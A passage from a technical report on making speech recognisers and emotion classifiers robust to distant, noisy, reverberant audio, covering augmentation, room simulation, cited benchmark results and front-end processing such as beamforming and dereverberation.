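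Real recordings still helped more than synthetic speech. With reinforcement learning alone, adding five hours of real calls to the 54 synthetic hours lowered the error rate from 22.09% to 15.51%, and adding all 54 real hours lowered it to 12.61%. Extra synthetic speech did not always help. With one hour of real calls, 25 synthetic hours gave an error rate of 16.77%, but 54 gave 20.32%.

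## Training on speech distorted on purpose

Real recordings from homes are probably the best way to reduce mismatch, but they are slow to collect and expensive to label. Developers therefore distort clean speech they already have, which is called augmentation. *Reproducing On-Device Data Accurately for Private-by-Design Voice Control*, an engineering article from the smart speaker maker Sonos, adds privacy as a reason, since training on customers' own commands would mean storing them and having someone transcribe them.

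### The procedure

Each training example goes through steps that follow the signal equation, y = g · (h * s) + n:

1. Pick a clean clip, s, with its label, such as a transcript or an emotion.
2. Pick an impulse response, h, and convolve the clip with it.
3. Draw a level change, g, and multiply the reverberant speech by it.
4. Pick a noise recording. If it contains no reflections, convolve it with an impulse response from another point in the same room.
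5. Draw an SNR, scale the noise to fit it, and add the noise to the speech.
6. Train the model on the result, with the original label.

The order of steps 2 and 3 does not affect the result. Programs usually make new random draws each time a clip comes up, so the model rarely trains on the same example twice. Sonos also adds the music the device is playing, then runs the mixture through the front end of its real speakers, so the recogniser trains on the kind of signal it will receive in use.

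A two-second recording of "turn off the kitchen light" has 32,000 samples and a level of −20 dB relative to the largest value the device can store. To distort it, the program first convolves it with a half-second impulse response of unit energy. This leaves the level at about −20 dB, and the reverberation of the last syllable lengthens the clip to 39,999 samples. The program then draws a random level change of −9 dB and multiplies every sample by 0.35, which lowers the speech to −29 dB. Next, it draws an SNR of 10 dB and picks a recording of a running tap at −25 dB. The tap has to be at −39 dB, so the program multiplies it by 0.2 and adds it to the speech. The label is still "turn off the kitchen light".

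### How normalising can cancel the level change

The 9 dB cut in this example may have no effect. Without it, the speech would be at −20 dB and the tap, scaled to the same SNR, at −30 dB, so the mixture would be the same except that every sample would be 2.8 times as large. If the software then divides each finished clip by its largest sample, the two clips become the same training example, apart from rounding errors. Chen and colleagues scale clips this way in ARASID to even out the energy of near and distant voices.

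Changing the speech level helps a model learn to handle weak speech only if it also lowers the SNR. One way to do this is to draw the noise level independently of the speech level. If the tap noise stays at −30 dB, the same 9 dB cut in speech level lowers the SNR from 10 dB to 1 dB, and normalising the level cannot restore it. Another way is to draw lower SNRs for more distant talkers.

### Where impulse responses come from

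The most faithful impulse responses come from real rooms, but someone has to visit each room to measure them. In *Distant speech emotion recognition in an indoor human-robot interaction scenario*, Grágeda, Busso and colleagues measured them with a robot's microphones, at three positions in a room and 21 angles of the robot's head. A loudspeaker played a tone that glided from 64 to 8,000 Hz. They convolved each recording with the same glide reversed in time, which compresses the long tone into something close to a click. A glide works better than a real click because it puts far more energy into the room, so the reflections stand out above the noise.

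The image method calculates the reflections instead. It treats each wall as a mirror and replaces each reflection with a mirror image of the talker. In the example room, the talker's image in the floor lies 1.2 m below it, and the straight line from there to the smart speaker is 3.84 m long, which is exactly how far the floor reflection travels. Images of images give the later reflections. Each image adds one spike to the impulse response:

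height = r^k / d, arriving after d / 343 seconds

Here d is the distance to the image in metres, k is the number of bounces, and r is the fraction of the amplitude left after each bounce. When r is 0.91, the floor reflection has a height of 0.24, compared with 0.33 for the direct sound.

The value of r depends on the T60 the developer wants. In 2017, Kim, Misra and colleagues, in *Generation of large-scale simulated utterances in virtual rooms to train deep-neural networks*, first computed the absorption α, the share of energy that a surface removes at each bounce, from the room's volume V and surface area S:

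α = 1 − exp(−0.16 · V / (S · T60))

For the example room, α is 0.17, so 83% of the energy remains after each bounce. Amplitude is the square root of energy, so the usual relation is r = √(1 − α), which gives 0.91. The paper gives r = √(1 − α²), which yields 0.985 and would make the sound last about three seconds instead of half a second. This may be a misprint, but anyone implementing the formula should use the usual version.

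The image method is fast for box-shaped rooms. In a furnished room, the number of possible paths grows as the number of surfaces raised to the power of the number of bounces, so 30 surfaces and six bounces give 729 million paths. Simulators therefore often compute the early reflections exactly and estimate the later ones by ray tracing, which sends out many random rays and keeps those that reach the microphone. Both methods treat sound as travelling in straight lines, which is inaccurate at low frequencies. Hybrid simulators, like the one used for FFASR, solve the wave equation for those frequencies instead.

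The crudest method is to apply a reverberation effect from audio software, without reference to any particular room. These effects have a few settings: the wet/dry ratio (how much reverberant sound to mix with the original), diffusion (how densely the reflections follow each other) and decay (how quickly they fade). They take little computation, but nobody can look up the right settings for a given living room, so a developer has to try many combinations.

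### The Google Home study

The paper by Kim and colleagues describes how Google trained the recogniser for its first smart speaker. The recogniser is now dated, but the approach is still common. Before the speaker went on sale, Google had few recordings of people talking to it from across a room. It had 18,000 hours of transcribed English, about 22 million utterances, which the team calls relatively clean.

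The team generated 3,000,100 room configurations for the image method. Rooms were 3 to 10 m wide, 3 to 8 m long and 2.5 to 6 m high, with T60 values from 0 to 900 milliseconds. Each room had one talker, up to three noise sources and two microphones 71 mm apart. SNRs ranged from 0 to 30 dB, with an average of 12 dB, and depended on the talker's distance. On every pass through the training data, each utterance got a new room and new noise.

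The test set consisted of 13,795 voice searches rerecorded with three Google Home devices, each in five places in a room resembling a living room. The table shows the word error rates (%) of two recognisers, one trained with the simulator and one without.

| Test recordings | With simulation | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Original voice searches | 11.97 | 12.02 |
| Simulated noise | 19.55 | 47.88 |
| Device 1, rerecorded | 21.98 | 50.14 |
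| Device 2, rerecorded | 22.23 | 48.65 |
| Device 3, rerecorded | 22.05 | 56.27 |
| Device 3, with noise | 34.83 | 76.01 |
| Device 3, with other talkers | 44.79 | 78.95 |

Training with simulation more than halved the errors on every device without increasing them on the original recordings. The study's greatest strength is that this gain carried over from simulated rooms to a real one. However, the comparison probably overstates the benefit a little. Both recognisers took two microphone channels as input, but the one without simulation trained on a single channel copied twice, so it could not learn how the two signals differ. Some of the 28-point gap may come from that.

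The simulated rooms were also rough approximations. The team used 17³ images per source, which is 4,913 (the paper gives 4,912). If these form a cube with 17 images along each side, the farthest one in a room the size of the example is about 55 m away, so the impulse response stops after 0.16 seconds, whatever the intended T60. The recogniser still coped with a real living room.

### How realistic the rooms need to be

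Treble Technologies, which sells a hybrid simulator, published two studies in 2026 that tested whether more physically accurate simulation helps. In both, the company trained a speech enhancer, a network that cleans up a recording before a separate recogniser transcribes it, and tested it with impulse responses measured in real rooms.

Götz, Milo and colleagues (2026), in *Improving multichannel speech enhancement through accurate room-acoustic simulations*, trained the same six-microphone enhancer on three sets of rooms. The first was plain boxes with random sizes and decay times. The second was boxes matched to the dimensions, positions and decay times of 324 furnished rooms, and the third was a hybrid simulation of those furnished rooms. Hybrid training gave a median word error rate 30% lower than the random boxes and 16% lower than the matched boxes. About half the benefit therefore came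 from choosing sensible sizes and decay times, which a developer can do with free software.

The headline figure of 38% comes from recordings in which talkers overlapped 40% of the time, so it reflects competing speech more than reverberation. When one person spoke at a time with long pauses, the advantage over matched box simulations was 8.7%, and the confidence interval included zero. The box simulations also treated the microphones as if they were in free air, whereas the hybrid simulation modelled the solid sphere that held them, so some of the remaining gap may come from modelling the device rather than the room.

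Milo, Götz and colleagues repeated the comparison with one microphone in *Training DeepFilterNet with Accurate Room Acoustic Simulations Improves Single-Channel Speech Enhancement* (2026). The recogniser had a word error rate of 2.2% on clean speech and 16.7% on noisy, reverberant speech. Enhancement lowered the rate on noisy, reverberant speech to 14.5% when the enhancement model was trained on box-shaped rooms and to 12.7% when it was trained on hybrid rooms. With about a fifth of the speech data, training on box-shaped rooms lowered it only to 16.6%, while training on hybrid rooms lowered it to 14.7%.

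The team changed the geometry, furniture, materials and method together, so it cannot attribute the result to any one of them. It also used the same impulse response for the speech and the noise in training. The team kept this flaw so its results would be comparable with earlier work, but correcting it might help more than simulating the physics better.

Some systems still train on simulated rooms that are plain boxes. *The Voice on the Line* (2026) describes a system, published in October, that isolates the voice of the person on a call. It trains on 2,761 hours of clean speech in more than 131 languages, placed in 20,000 box-shaped rooms made with the image method. The rooms are generated at random, and only 3.3% are car cabins because the program often fails to fit the talkers into such a small space and draws a new room instead.

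### Augmenting current recognisers

Saini and colleagues say simulated reverberation is now a routine part of training. Some developers also add a separate round of training on distorted speech at the end. *Design of the IBM Granite 5.0 TurboCTC ASR Model* (2026) describes a recogniser that trains for one extra pass on pairs of clips, one clean and one distorted. The distorted copy has a 25% chance of added noise, a 50% chance of reverberation, a 30% chance of a narrower frequency range, and a 15% chance of compression or coarser rounding.

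Each distortion is drawn independently, so 22% of the "distorted" copies have no distortion and only one in eight has both noise and reverberation, though homes usually have both. The recipe also has no step that changes the signal level. IBM credits this training with helping its models into the ten most accurate on the FFASR ranking, where they were also the two fastest. That is notable because small, fast models tend to do badly at a distance, but the ranking doesn't measure how much the extra training contributed.

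*LOTUSDIS* (2025) presents a collection of Thai meeting recordings and tests a recogniser fine-tuned on speech from a single close microphone. On that microphone its word error rate was 19.26%, better than a version trained on all the microphones. On distant microphones it averaged 79.54%, and on the worst, 3 m away, it reached 97.95%. Adding measured impulse responses to the training clips lowered the distant average to 65.39%. The paper concludes that simple augmentation can bridge the gap, which seems too strong because the recogniser still makes about two errors for every three words at a distance.

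Similar comparisons for speech language models seem to be scarce. *Mega-ASR* scales up acoustic simulation to train a recogniser, and the same data could train an assistant. The benefit would be harder to measure in an assistant, because many of its failures have nothing to do with sound. Measuring it would require training the same model twice, with and without distorted speech, and testing both versions on identical requests.

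### Eighty artificial rooms for every voice

In 2019, Chen and colleagues used augmentation to build ARASID, a speaker-identification system that needs only one close recording of each person. It applies a software reverberation effect to that recording with five wet/dry ratios, four decay settings and four diffusion settings, which makes 80 artificial rooms. It then builds a separate statistical model of the voice in each room, plus one for the original, so a family of four has 324 models. When someone speaks, the system compares the sound with all of them and names the person whose model fits best.

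The team tested the idea on audiobook recordings played by a laptop up to 4 m from the microphones, and on 12 people speaking live up to 6 m away. The system had to choose among three or four people. The table shows accuracy (%) for the largest models in each test. "Normalisation" here means subtracting the average of each sound feature over the clip.

| Method | Replayed, 1 m | Replayed, 4 m | Live, 1.5 m | Live, 6 m |
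|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 91.5 | 86.6 | 85.0 | 78.3 |
| Normalisation only | 82.7 | 74.3 | 92.1 | 90.0 |
| Artificial reverberation only | 80.0 | 75.4 | 90.6 | 88.3 |
| Both | 98.6 | 96.1 | 95.3 | 91.7 |

On the replayed recordings, artificial reverberation and normalisation each made results worse alone but helped when combined. This is probably because normalisation removes the colouring from the laptop's loudspeaker and the early reflections, which artificial reverberation cannot imitate, while artificial reverberation accounts for the late tail of the impulse response. Each method helped by itself on live speech, which did not pass through a loudspeaker.

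ARASID was less accurate when it combined scores from several rooms. A vote across all the models was 57.6% accurate at 3 m, against 95.7% for the single best match. At most a few of the 80 rooms can resemble the real one, and the rest only add wrong answers. The system could also decline to answer when the top two people had nearly the same score. This removed more than 80% of wrong identifications and lost about 10% of correct ones, which is worthwhile for a device that keeps a log of who said what.

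### Varying loudness for a robot

Few studies have measured the effect of loudness variation alone, but Lakomkin, Zamani and colleagues (2018) did in *On the Robustness of Speech Emotion Recognition for Human-Robot Interaction*. They trained a network to label acted speech as angry, happy, neutral or sad, then played the same kind of speech to a humanoid robot's head from loudspeakers 1.6 m away, while projectors, computers and the robot's own machinery hummed. The network's F1 score fell from 53.1% on the original clips to 14.4% on speech played to the robot.

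The team then trained it again with four random distortions: a gain between −6 and +3 dB, a change of tempo, household noise nearly as strong as the speech, and measured impulse responses. None of the training data came from the robot. The score rose to 41.1% on the robot and was 54.0% on clean clips. The team then left out one distortion at a time to find out which ones mattered. The table shows the relative change in F1.

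| Distortion left out | Clean clips (%) | Robot recordings (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Tempo | +2.3 | −6.0 |
| Loudness | +5.1 | −2.7 |
| Background noise | +9.7 | −36.8 |
| Impulse responses | +5.3 | +1.9 |

Training with varied loudness raised F1 on the robot by about one point, while training with added noise raised it by about 15. The team scaled its features with averages from the whole training set, which preserves differences in level between clips, so normalisation does not explain the small gain from loudness. The range of loudness may have been too narrow. The largest cut was 6 dB, but direct sound weakens by 14.5 dB when the distance to the microphone grows from 0.3 m to 1.6 m. Even when trained with all four distortions, the network recognised sadness poorly. Lakomkin and colleagues suspect that the actors' sad speech was quiet and so closest in level to the noise. The 2021 emotion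 study gave the same explanation for its own sad clips.

Grágeda and colleagues trained a model on speech distorted with impulse responses from the room where they tested their robot. The model predicted how energetic, dominant and positive a voice sounded, and they added up the three agreement scores, each at most 1. A model trained on the original podcast speech scored 1.431 on podcasts and 0.314 on the robot's recordings. Training with simulated distortion and combining the robot's four microphones raised the second score to 0.879, which the team reports as a 180% gain. However, combining the microphones alone raised the original model's score to 0.681, so the new training added only 29%. The score for how positive a voice sounded fell from 0.118 to 0.100.

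### Distortions nobody anticipated

*Implicit Design Choices and Their Impact on Emotion Recognition Model Development* (Jaiswal, 2023) tested whether augmentation also helps a model handle kinds of noise that were left out of its training. Two emotion classifiers were each trained on clean speech, on speech with every kind of noise in the test, and on speech with every kind except the one being tested. The classifier built on wav2vec 2.0, a network that learns from raw sound, judged whether a voice was low, medium or high in energy. It was right 70% of the time on clean clips, where guessing would give 33%. On noisy clips, it was right 53% of the time after training on clean speech, 60% after training on other noises and 62% after training that included the same noise.

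So most of the benefit carried over to unfamiliar noise. Reverberation was harder. The version trained on clean speech scored 35% on reverberant speech, no better than guessing, and even training on reverberant speech raised that only to 55%.

The usual simulated distortions also leave out changes in the talker, who may move around, raise their voice over noise or get angry. When Chen and colleagues trained ARASID on three actors' neutral speech and tested it on angry speech from 3 m, artificial reverberation raised accuracy only from 50.0% to 58.3%. The Virginia team's conflict detector, also trained on simulated distortion, lost accuracy in real homes.

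### The price on clean speech

A model with a fixed capacity may give up some accuracy on clean speech to handle distorted speech. Google's recogniser lost no accuracy on clean speech, perhaps because it was trained on 18,000 hours of audio. The robot's emotion classifier, trained on about 5,500 clips, did lose some, and leaving noise out of its training raised its clean score by nearly 10%. However, the version trained with all four distortions did slightly better on clean clips than the version trained with none, so the effects do not simply add up, and some of the smaller differences are probably due to chance.

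IBM guards against losing accuracy on clean speech in two ways. Each training pair includes a clean recording, so the model keeps training on ordinary speech. After this extra training, the team blends the new weights with the old ones. If a weight was 0.80 before and 1.00 after, an even blend sets it to 0.90. Blending needs no further training, and developers can shift the blend towards the old weights if clean accuracy has dropped too far.

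### When the label stops being true

The last step of the procedure keeps the original label, which assumes that the distortion has not changed the right answer. For emotion, the right answer is what people hear, so Jaiswal tested this assumption with listeners. The study altered each of 900 acted clips in ten ways, making 9,000 pairs of original and altered speech. Three online workers judged whether the two clips in each pair expressed the same emotion. The table shows how often the majority heard a change in how positive or how energetic the voice sounded.

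| Alteration | More or less positive (%) | More or less energetic (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Background sound (household, human or natural) | 1–5 | 0–1 |
| Reverberation | 4 | 1 |
| Whole clip faster by a quarter | 13 | 3 |
| Whole clip slower by a quarter | 28 | 6 |
| Raised pitch | 22 | 7 |
| Lowered pitch | 29 | 10 |
| Added laughter | 16 | 17 |
| Added crying | 20 | 22 |

Jaiswal's text swaps the two figures for laughter and raised pitch, so it is unclear which scale they belong to. Either way, background sound rarely changed the emotion people heard, even when it was as loud as the speech. The worry that heavy noise makes emotion labels false therefore looks exaggerated for dishes and running taps. But the test may understate the problem, because the workers had the clean clip for comparison, and people who heard only the noisy version might have judged it differently.

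The alterations that did change the label are common in augmentation recipes. Jaiswal advises against changing the speed of a whole utterance by more than 5%, but Lakomkin and colleagues varied it from 85% to 120% of the original speed. A model trained on neutral speech with added laughter, still labelled neutral, learns to ignore a sound that people would treat as a clue to emotion, and it then scores higher on a test with the same false labels. When Jaiswal included the label-changing alterations in both training and testing, one classifier's score rose from 60% to 66% for energy and from 52% to 59% for positivity, although some of its "correct" answers no longer matched what listeners heard.

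Transcripts are safer, because the talker said the same words whatever the noise. They become a problem when the words are inaudible. Suppose a loud tap has reduced "five" and "nine" to the same vowel, as in the alarm example. If the training clips contain twice as many fives as nines, the best the model can learn is to give "five" a probability of two-thirds. That is a fair estimate of its uncertainty, but the transcript it outputs contains only the word "five". Clips in which noise hides whole phrases are worse, because their labels train a recogniser to write words that are inaudible in the audio. Similarly, if a level cut leaves the speech in a clip far below the noise and the label is still "speech", a speech detector learns to respond to a running tap.

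Developers can avoid much of this by limiting how far level and SNR can fall together, or by having people listen to a sample of the worst clips. For an assistant, they could also change the label. If the house number in a delivery request is inaudible, the label could be "What is the street number?" instead of an order to number 15.

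## Treating the sound before the model receives it

Developers can also leave the model as it is and repair the speech in the front end, which is everything that processes the sound before the main model receives it. Each front-end method helps with some distortions and does little for others.

| Method | What it addresses | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic gain control | Weak or uneven level | Raise the SNR |
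| Per-channel energy normalisation | Weak level, steady noise | Recover speech below the noise |
| Beamforming with several microphones | Distance and noise | Remove much reverberation |
| Linear prediction | Late reflections | Remove noise |
| Neural enhancement | Noise and some reverberation | Recover sounds that noise has hidden completely |

### Adjusting the level

*On the Robustness of Deep Learning-Based Speech Enhancement*, an Amazon paper by Chhetri, Hilmes and colleagues, specifies that a smart speaker has to handle speech and noise at levels from 70 to 5 dB below the largest value it can store. The loudest signals in that range have about 1,800 times the amplitude of the faintest.

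Automatic gain control reduces differences in speech level by keeping a running estimate of the level and applying the gain needed to bring it to a target. If the target is −25 dB and a soft voice arrives at −45 dB, the gain rises to 20 dB. If the gain adjusts too slowly, the words after a dropped pan are too quiet because the crash has pushed the gain down. If it adjusts too quickly, it amplifies the sound of a running tap in every pause and flattens the changes in energy that an emotion classifier may need. Designers therefore often let the gain fall quickly and rise slowly, and freeze it when voice activity detection finds no speech.

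Per-channel energy normalisation (PCEN), which Google researchers developed for detecting wake words at a distance, works separately in each frequency band and replaces the logarithm in log-mel features. It first keeps a smoothed average M of the energy E in each band f:

M(t, f) = (1 − s) · M(t − 1, f) + s · E(t, f)

It then divides the energy by this average and compresses the result:

PCEN(t, f) = (E(t, f) / (ε + M(t, f))^α + δ)^r − δ^r

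Here t counts frames, s sets how quickly the average follows the sound, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The exponent α sets how much of the level to remove, while δ and r control the compression. Common settings are s = 0.025, α = 0.98, δ = 2 and r = 0.5.

A 12 dB cut lowers the energy E and its running average M equally, so the division cancels 98% of the cut in decibels and leaves a change of about 0.24 dB. The division also reduces steady noise, whose energy stays close to its average. With α treated as 1, a running tap gives an output of 0.32, while the first frame of a vowel 20 dB louder gives 4.1. If someone holds the vowel for 0.4 seconds, the average rises toward the vowel's energy and the output drops to about 0.5.

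PCEN therefore emphasises the beginnings of sounds, which reverberation leaves fairly sharp. It also weakens the reverberant tail of a vowel, since M is still high when the vowel stops. But for the same reason, it weakens a faint consonant straight after the vowel.

### Combining several microphones

Beamforming combines the signals of several microphones to favour sound from one direction. The simplest version is delay-and-sum. Suppose a smart speaker has two microphones 7 cm apart and the talker is off to one side. The voice reaches the nearer microphone 0.2 milliseconds, or about three samples, earlier. Software delays that microphone's signal by three samples and then averages the two signals. The delay lines up the two copies of the voice, but not the copies of sound from most other directions.

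The benefit is easy to calculate if the noise at each microphone is unrelated to the noise at the others. After the delays, the average of N microphones is

s + (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_N) / N

Averaging leaves the speech s unchanged. If each noise has power σ², their sum has power Nσ², because the powers of unrelated noises add. Dividing the sum by N divides its power by N², which leaves σ² / N. The SNR improves by a factor of N, or 10 · log₁₀(N) dB, so doubling the number of microphones adds 3 dB. Eight microphones would raise the SNR of the direct speech at the smart speaker in the example room from 0.5 dB to 9.5 dB. A single microphone would have to be about 1.1 m from the talker to reach the same SNR.

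Household noise is rarely independent from one microphone to the next. A 200 Hz hum has a wavelength of 1.7 m, so microphones a few centimetres apart pick up almost the same hum, and averaging their signals removes hardly any of it. A minimum variance distortionless response (MVDR) beamformer works better. It measures how the noise at the different microphones is related, usually when nobody is talking, and weights their signals to let through as little noise as possible while leaving sound from the talker's direction unchanged.

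However, a cleaner signal does not guarantee a better result. *Speech emotion recognition in real static and dynamic human-robot interaction scenarios* (Grágeda, Busso and colleagues, 2024) compared the two beamformers, MVDR and delay-and-sum, on a robot that moved back and forth and turned its head while loudspeakers about two metres away played speech and noise. MVDR gave the higher SNR, but both methods improved an emotion model's average agreement with human ratings by 116%. With a newer model built on wav2vec 2.0, only delay-and-sum helped. The team assumed that the robot knew the talker's direction, for instance from a camera. A smart speaker has to estimate the direction from the sound, and reflections can cause errors. Smart glasses avoid this problem because their beamformer can always point at the wearer's mouth, as in *Multi-Channel Differential ASR for Robust Wearer Speech Recognition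 on Smart Glasses* (2025).

Beamforming also helps speech recognition. *Data-independent Beamforming for End-to-end Multichannel Multi-speaker ASR* (2025) reports that beamforming lowered a recogniser's word error rate from 14.82% to 12.27% in one version and 10.53% in another, relative reductions of 17% and 29%. The team trained the recogniser on beamformed sound, so it received the same kind of signal in training and in use.

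A model can also take input from several microphones without beamforming. *Multi-Microphone and Multi-Modal Emotion Recognition in Reverberant Environment* (Cohen, Hazan and Gannot, 2024) tested this on acted speech convolved with impulse responses from seven real rooms, recorded with a three-microphone phone. A model trained on clean speech recognised eight emotions with an average accuracy of 42%. Training on reverberant speech raised this to 57%, and using all three microphones raised it to 62%, though the last gain was often within the margin of error. Both three-microphone versions merged the microphones' spectrograms, which discards the small differences in arrival time that beamforming relies on.

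### Why software cannot simply undo the room

Reverberation is a convolution with the room impulse response, so a filter that reverses the convolution should return the dry speech. In the example at the start of this report, a room with a direct sound of 0.8 and a reflection of 0.6 two samples later turned the samples 1 and 0.5 into 0.8, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.3. A filter can remove the reflection by subtracting three-quarters of its own output from two samples earlier. The result is 0.8, 0.4, 0 and 0, which is the original speech at a slightly lower level.

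If the talker moves and the reflection arrives three samples after the direct sound instead of two, the old filter turns a single click into 0.8, 0, −0.6, 0.6, 0.45, −0.45 and so on. It leaves the real reflection in place and adds false ones. Together, the real and false reflections have 4.6 times the energy of the reflection the filter was meant to remove. At 16,000 samples per second, sound travels 2.1 cm per sample, so turning one's head could be enough to cause the error.

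The filter has other weaknesses even when the talker keeps still. At frequencies where the reflection arrives out of step with the direct sound, the two partly cancel, leaving an amplitude of 0.2. The filter has to multiply this by four to restore 0.8, which raises any noise at those frequencies by 12 dB. If the reflection were stronger than the direct sound, each correction would be larger than the one before, and the output would grow without limit. In any case, the device does not know the impulse response, because no one plays a test click at the talker's mouth to measure it.

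Lee, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Room Adaptive Conditioning Method for Sound Event Classification in Reverberant Environments*, tested how much an approximate impulse response helps. They trained a network to recognise 50 kinds of sound from echo-free recordings. Its accuracy was over 98% on similar recordings but below 50% in rooms with a T60 above 0.6 seconds. Trying to remove each room's reverberation with an impulse response measured at another point in the same room gave lower accuracy than no correction.

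The same approximate impulse responses were useful as an extra input. Lee and colleagues trained another network to take an impulse response along with the sound. They then played the test sounds in two real rooms and gave the network a response from a random point in each room. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Network | Corridor | Boardroom |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on echo-free sound | 56.2 | 58.7 |
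| Trained with simulated reverberation | 79.0 | 73.0 |
| Same, with impulse response as second input | 84.4 | 78.5 |

Most of the gain came from training on reverberant sound, and the hint added about five points. The sounds were isolated events, not speech, but the problem with the inverse filter comes from the room's geometry, so it applies equally to a voice.

### Predicting the late tail

Weighted prediction error, or WPE, is a standard way to reduce reverberation without knowing the room. Wang, Pandey and Wang (2025), in *A systematic study of DNN based speech enhancement*, describe it as a filter based on delayed linear prediction. In each frequency band, it estimates the late reflections in the current frame from earlier frames and subtracts them:

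x(t) = y(t) − [c₁ · y(t − D) + c₂ · y(t − D − 1) + …]

Here y is the recorded sound, x is the result, and D is a delay of a few frames. Software chooses the coefficients c to minimize the energy in x, giving loud frames less weight so they do not dominate. Without the delay, the filter would also remove part of the speech, because a held vowel closely resembles itself 10 milliseconds earlier. The delay also preserves early reflections, which usually help.

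WPE does not always help a recogniser. *LOTUSDIS*, the collection of Thai meetings, includes a test on single microphones with a version of Whisper fine-tuned on recordings from all the microphones. WPE raised the average word error rate from 21.6% to 35.9% on near microphones and from 49.5% to 56.1% on distant ones. The error rate rose most on the near microphones, where there was least reverberation to remove, which suggests that the filter was altering the speech itself. A traditional noise-reduction method also raised both averages, to 24.9% and 54.6%. WPE can do better with several microphones because it can then use all of them to predict the reverberant tail.

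### Removing noise with a neural network

Developers train an enhancement network on pairs of clean and distorted recordings until it can turn the distorted version into something close to the clean one. Many such networks produce a mask, which is a set of multipliers, one for each cell of the sound's spectrogram. A cell covers one frequency band in one short frame. A multiplier near 1 keeps the cell, and one near 0 silences it.

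A mask cannot separate speech from noise within a cell, because it multiplies both by the same number. In the alarm example, the "f" of "five" reached the smart speaker at 44 dB in noise of 50 dB. If both fall in the same cells, speech makes up 20% of the energy there. A network that sets each multiplier to the square root of the speech's share of the energy would multiply those cells by 0.45, which lowers them by 7 dB. The vowel, at 65 dB, makes up 97% of the energy in its cells and would hardly change. A listener would hear less hiss, but the "f" would be 28 dB weaker than the vowel instead of 21 dB, and its SNR would not improve.

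The clean half of each training pair also determines how much reverberation the network removes. Wang, Pandey and Wang keep the first 50 milliseconds of reflections. Chhetri and colleagues instead make the impulse response h fade faster after its largest peak, at sample m₀:

h_new(m) = h(m) · exp(−a · (m − m₀))

With a = 0.002 and 16,000 samples per second, a T60 of 0.5 seconds becomes 0.15 seconds. Venkatesh and colleagues, who found that early reflections help at a distance, also tested targets in which the reflections fade. In a small room, a fade over 0.3 seconds gave a predicted listener rating of 2.86, about the same as keeping the first 80 milliseconds of reflections unchanged. A fade over 0.5 seconds brought no further gain. The networks added a delay of 20 to 40 milliseconds, short enough for live conversation.

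### Features that change little with distance

A front end can also leave the sound alone and pass on only the features that distance barely affects. Salekin and colleagues tried this in their 2017 study of distant emotion recognition. The study is dated, since few systems now use hand-picked features, but it tests the idea unusually directly.

They used their recordings of 12 people reading aloud, 64 short scripts each. Of the seven microphones, one was 0.5 m away, three were at about 1.5 m, two at about 3 m and one at about 6 m. The team cut the recordings into frames of 25 milliseconds and computed 231 features for each frame. These were 77 basic measurements, such as pitch, loudness and the energy in different bands, together with how fast each one was changing and how fast that change was itself changing. For each feature, the team compared the value at distance d with the value at 0.5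 m:

distortion = |f₀.₅ − f_d| / f₀.₅ × 100%

Only 48 features changed by less than half across the distances, including 32 logarithmic band energies, pitch, and the probability that the vocal cords were vibrating. Every measure of change had a distortion above 100%, and the frame's overall loudness changed by at least half.

The selection rule has two flaws. Measures of change are often close to zero, so dividing by them gives very large percentages even when the absolute difference is small. The percentage change of a logarithm also depends on the unit of energy. A fall from 20 to 18 is a 10% change, but in another unit the same fall could be from 4 to 2, which is 50%. Some features may therefore have passed or failed because of their scale. Stable features aren't necessarily useful either, since a feature that never changes can't help distinguish emotions.

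To use the 48 features, the team built a classifier that works in four steps:

1. It reduces steady noise and removes everything below 80 Hz and above 3,000 Hz.
2. It replaces each frame with the three closest entries in a codebook of typical frames, so that small distortions often make no difference.
3. It converts the entries into lists of numbers that are similar for entries that tend to occur in similar surroundings when people express a given emotion.
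4. A network that reads the frames in order decides whether the emotion is present.

The team trained one such classifier for each emotion on clean acted speech from seven actors, then tested the classifiers on clips with artificial reverberation and lower sound levels. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Emotion | All 231 features | 48 stable features |
|---|---|---|
| Angry | 80.3 | 89.4 |
| Happy | 79.2 | 90.6 |
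| Sad | 81.0 | 90.9 |

Each emotion made up about a quarter of the clips, so a classifier that always answered "no" would be right about 75% of the time. The stable features also raised the share of true cases found from about 80% to over 90%, so the improvement is still real. But the scores are probably too high. The team chose its settings using results from the same kind of test, and the paper does not say whether the actors in the test clips also appeared in the training set.

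Salekin and colleagues then invited 12 families (38 people) to a laboratory to discuss family meals for 15 to 20 minutes. Three microphones stood 2.25, 3 and 5.3 m from the centre of a round table, so talkers were about 0.7 to 6.8 m from a microphone. Two trained assistants labelled the emotions. For each family, the team trained the classifiers on the nearest microphone's recordings of the other 11 families, then tested them on that family's recordings from all three microphones. The table shows accuracy in percent, with the strongest of four earlier methods for comparison.

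| Emotion | 2.25 m | 3 m | 5.3 m | Earlier method, 2.25 m | Earlier method, 5.3 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | 94.1 | 90.9 | 87.6 | 79.1 | 70.5 |
| Sad | 90.1 | 88.9 | 85.9 | 76.2 | 71.5 |
| Happy | 95.3 | 94.1 | 88.8 | 80.6 | 72.4 |

The error rate for anger and happiness still more than doubled between the nearest and farthest microphones, from about 5% to about 12%. The new method already led the earlier one by 14 to 15 points at 2.25 m, and its lead grew by only one or two points at 5.3 m, so most of its advantage had little to do with the extra distance. Happiness was easier to detect than it would be in acted speech, because about 40% of the happy clips contained laughter.

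The family test did not compare the 48 features with the full 231, so the evidence for selecting features comes from the artificially distorted clips. These scores also include the effect of a filter that discards overlapping speech, which raised them by up to two points.

### Cleaner sound, more errors

Neural enhancement usually makes speech sound better, but a recogniser may then transcribe it less accurately. Chondhekar, Murukuri and colleagues (2025) at the health company EkaCare demonstrated this in *When De-noising Hurts*, using 500 mock medical consultations in Indian English. They added three kinds of noise at three strengths each and cleaned the recordings with MetricGAN+, a widely used enhancement network from 2021. Four recognisers transcribed every version. The table gives their error rates in percent for background noise at an SNR of 10 dB and for the strongest white noise.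 These rates treat "5mg" and "five milligrams" as the same.

| Recogniser | Background noise, untreated | Background noise, cleaned | White noise, untreated | White noise, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 | 8.8 | 25.8 | 16.2 | 51.1 |
| Parakeet | 10.9 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 27.5 |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | 7.3 | 12.3 | 11.2 | 57.8 |
| Parrotlet-a | 4.2 | 9.2 | 7.7 | 22.5 |

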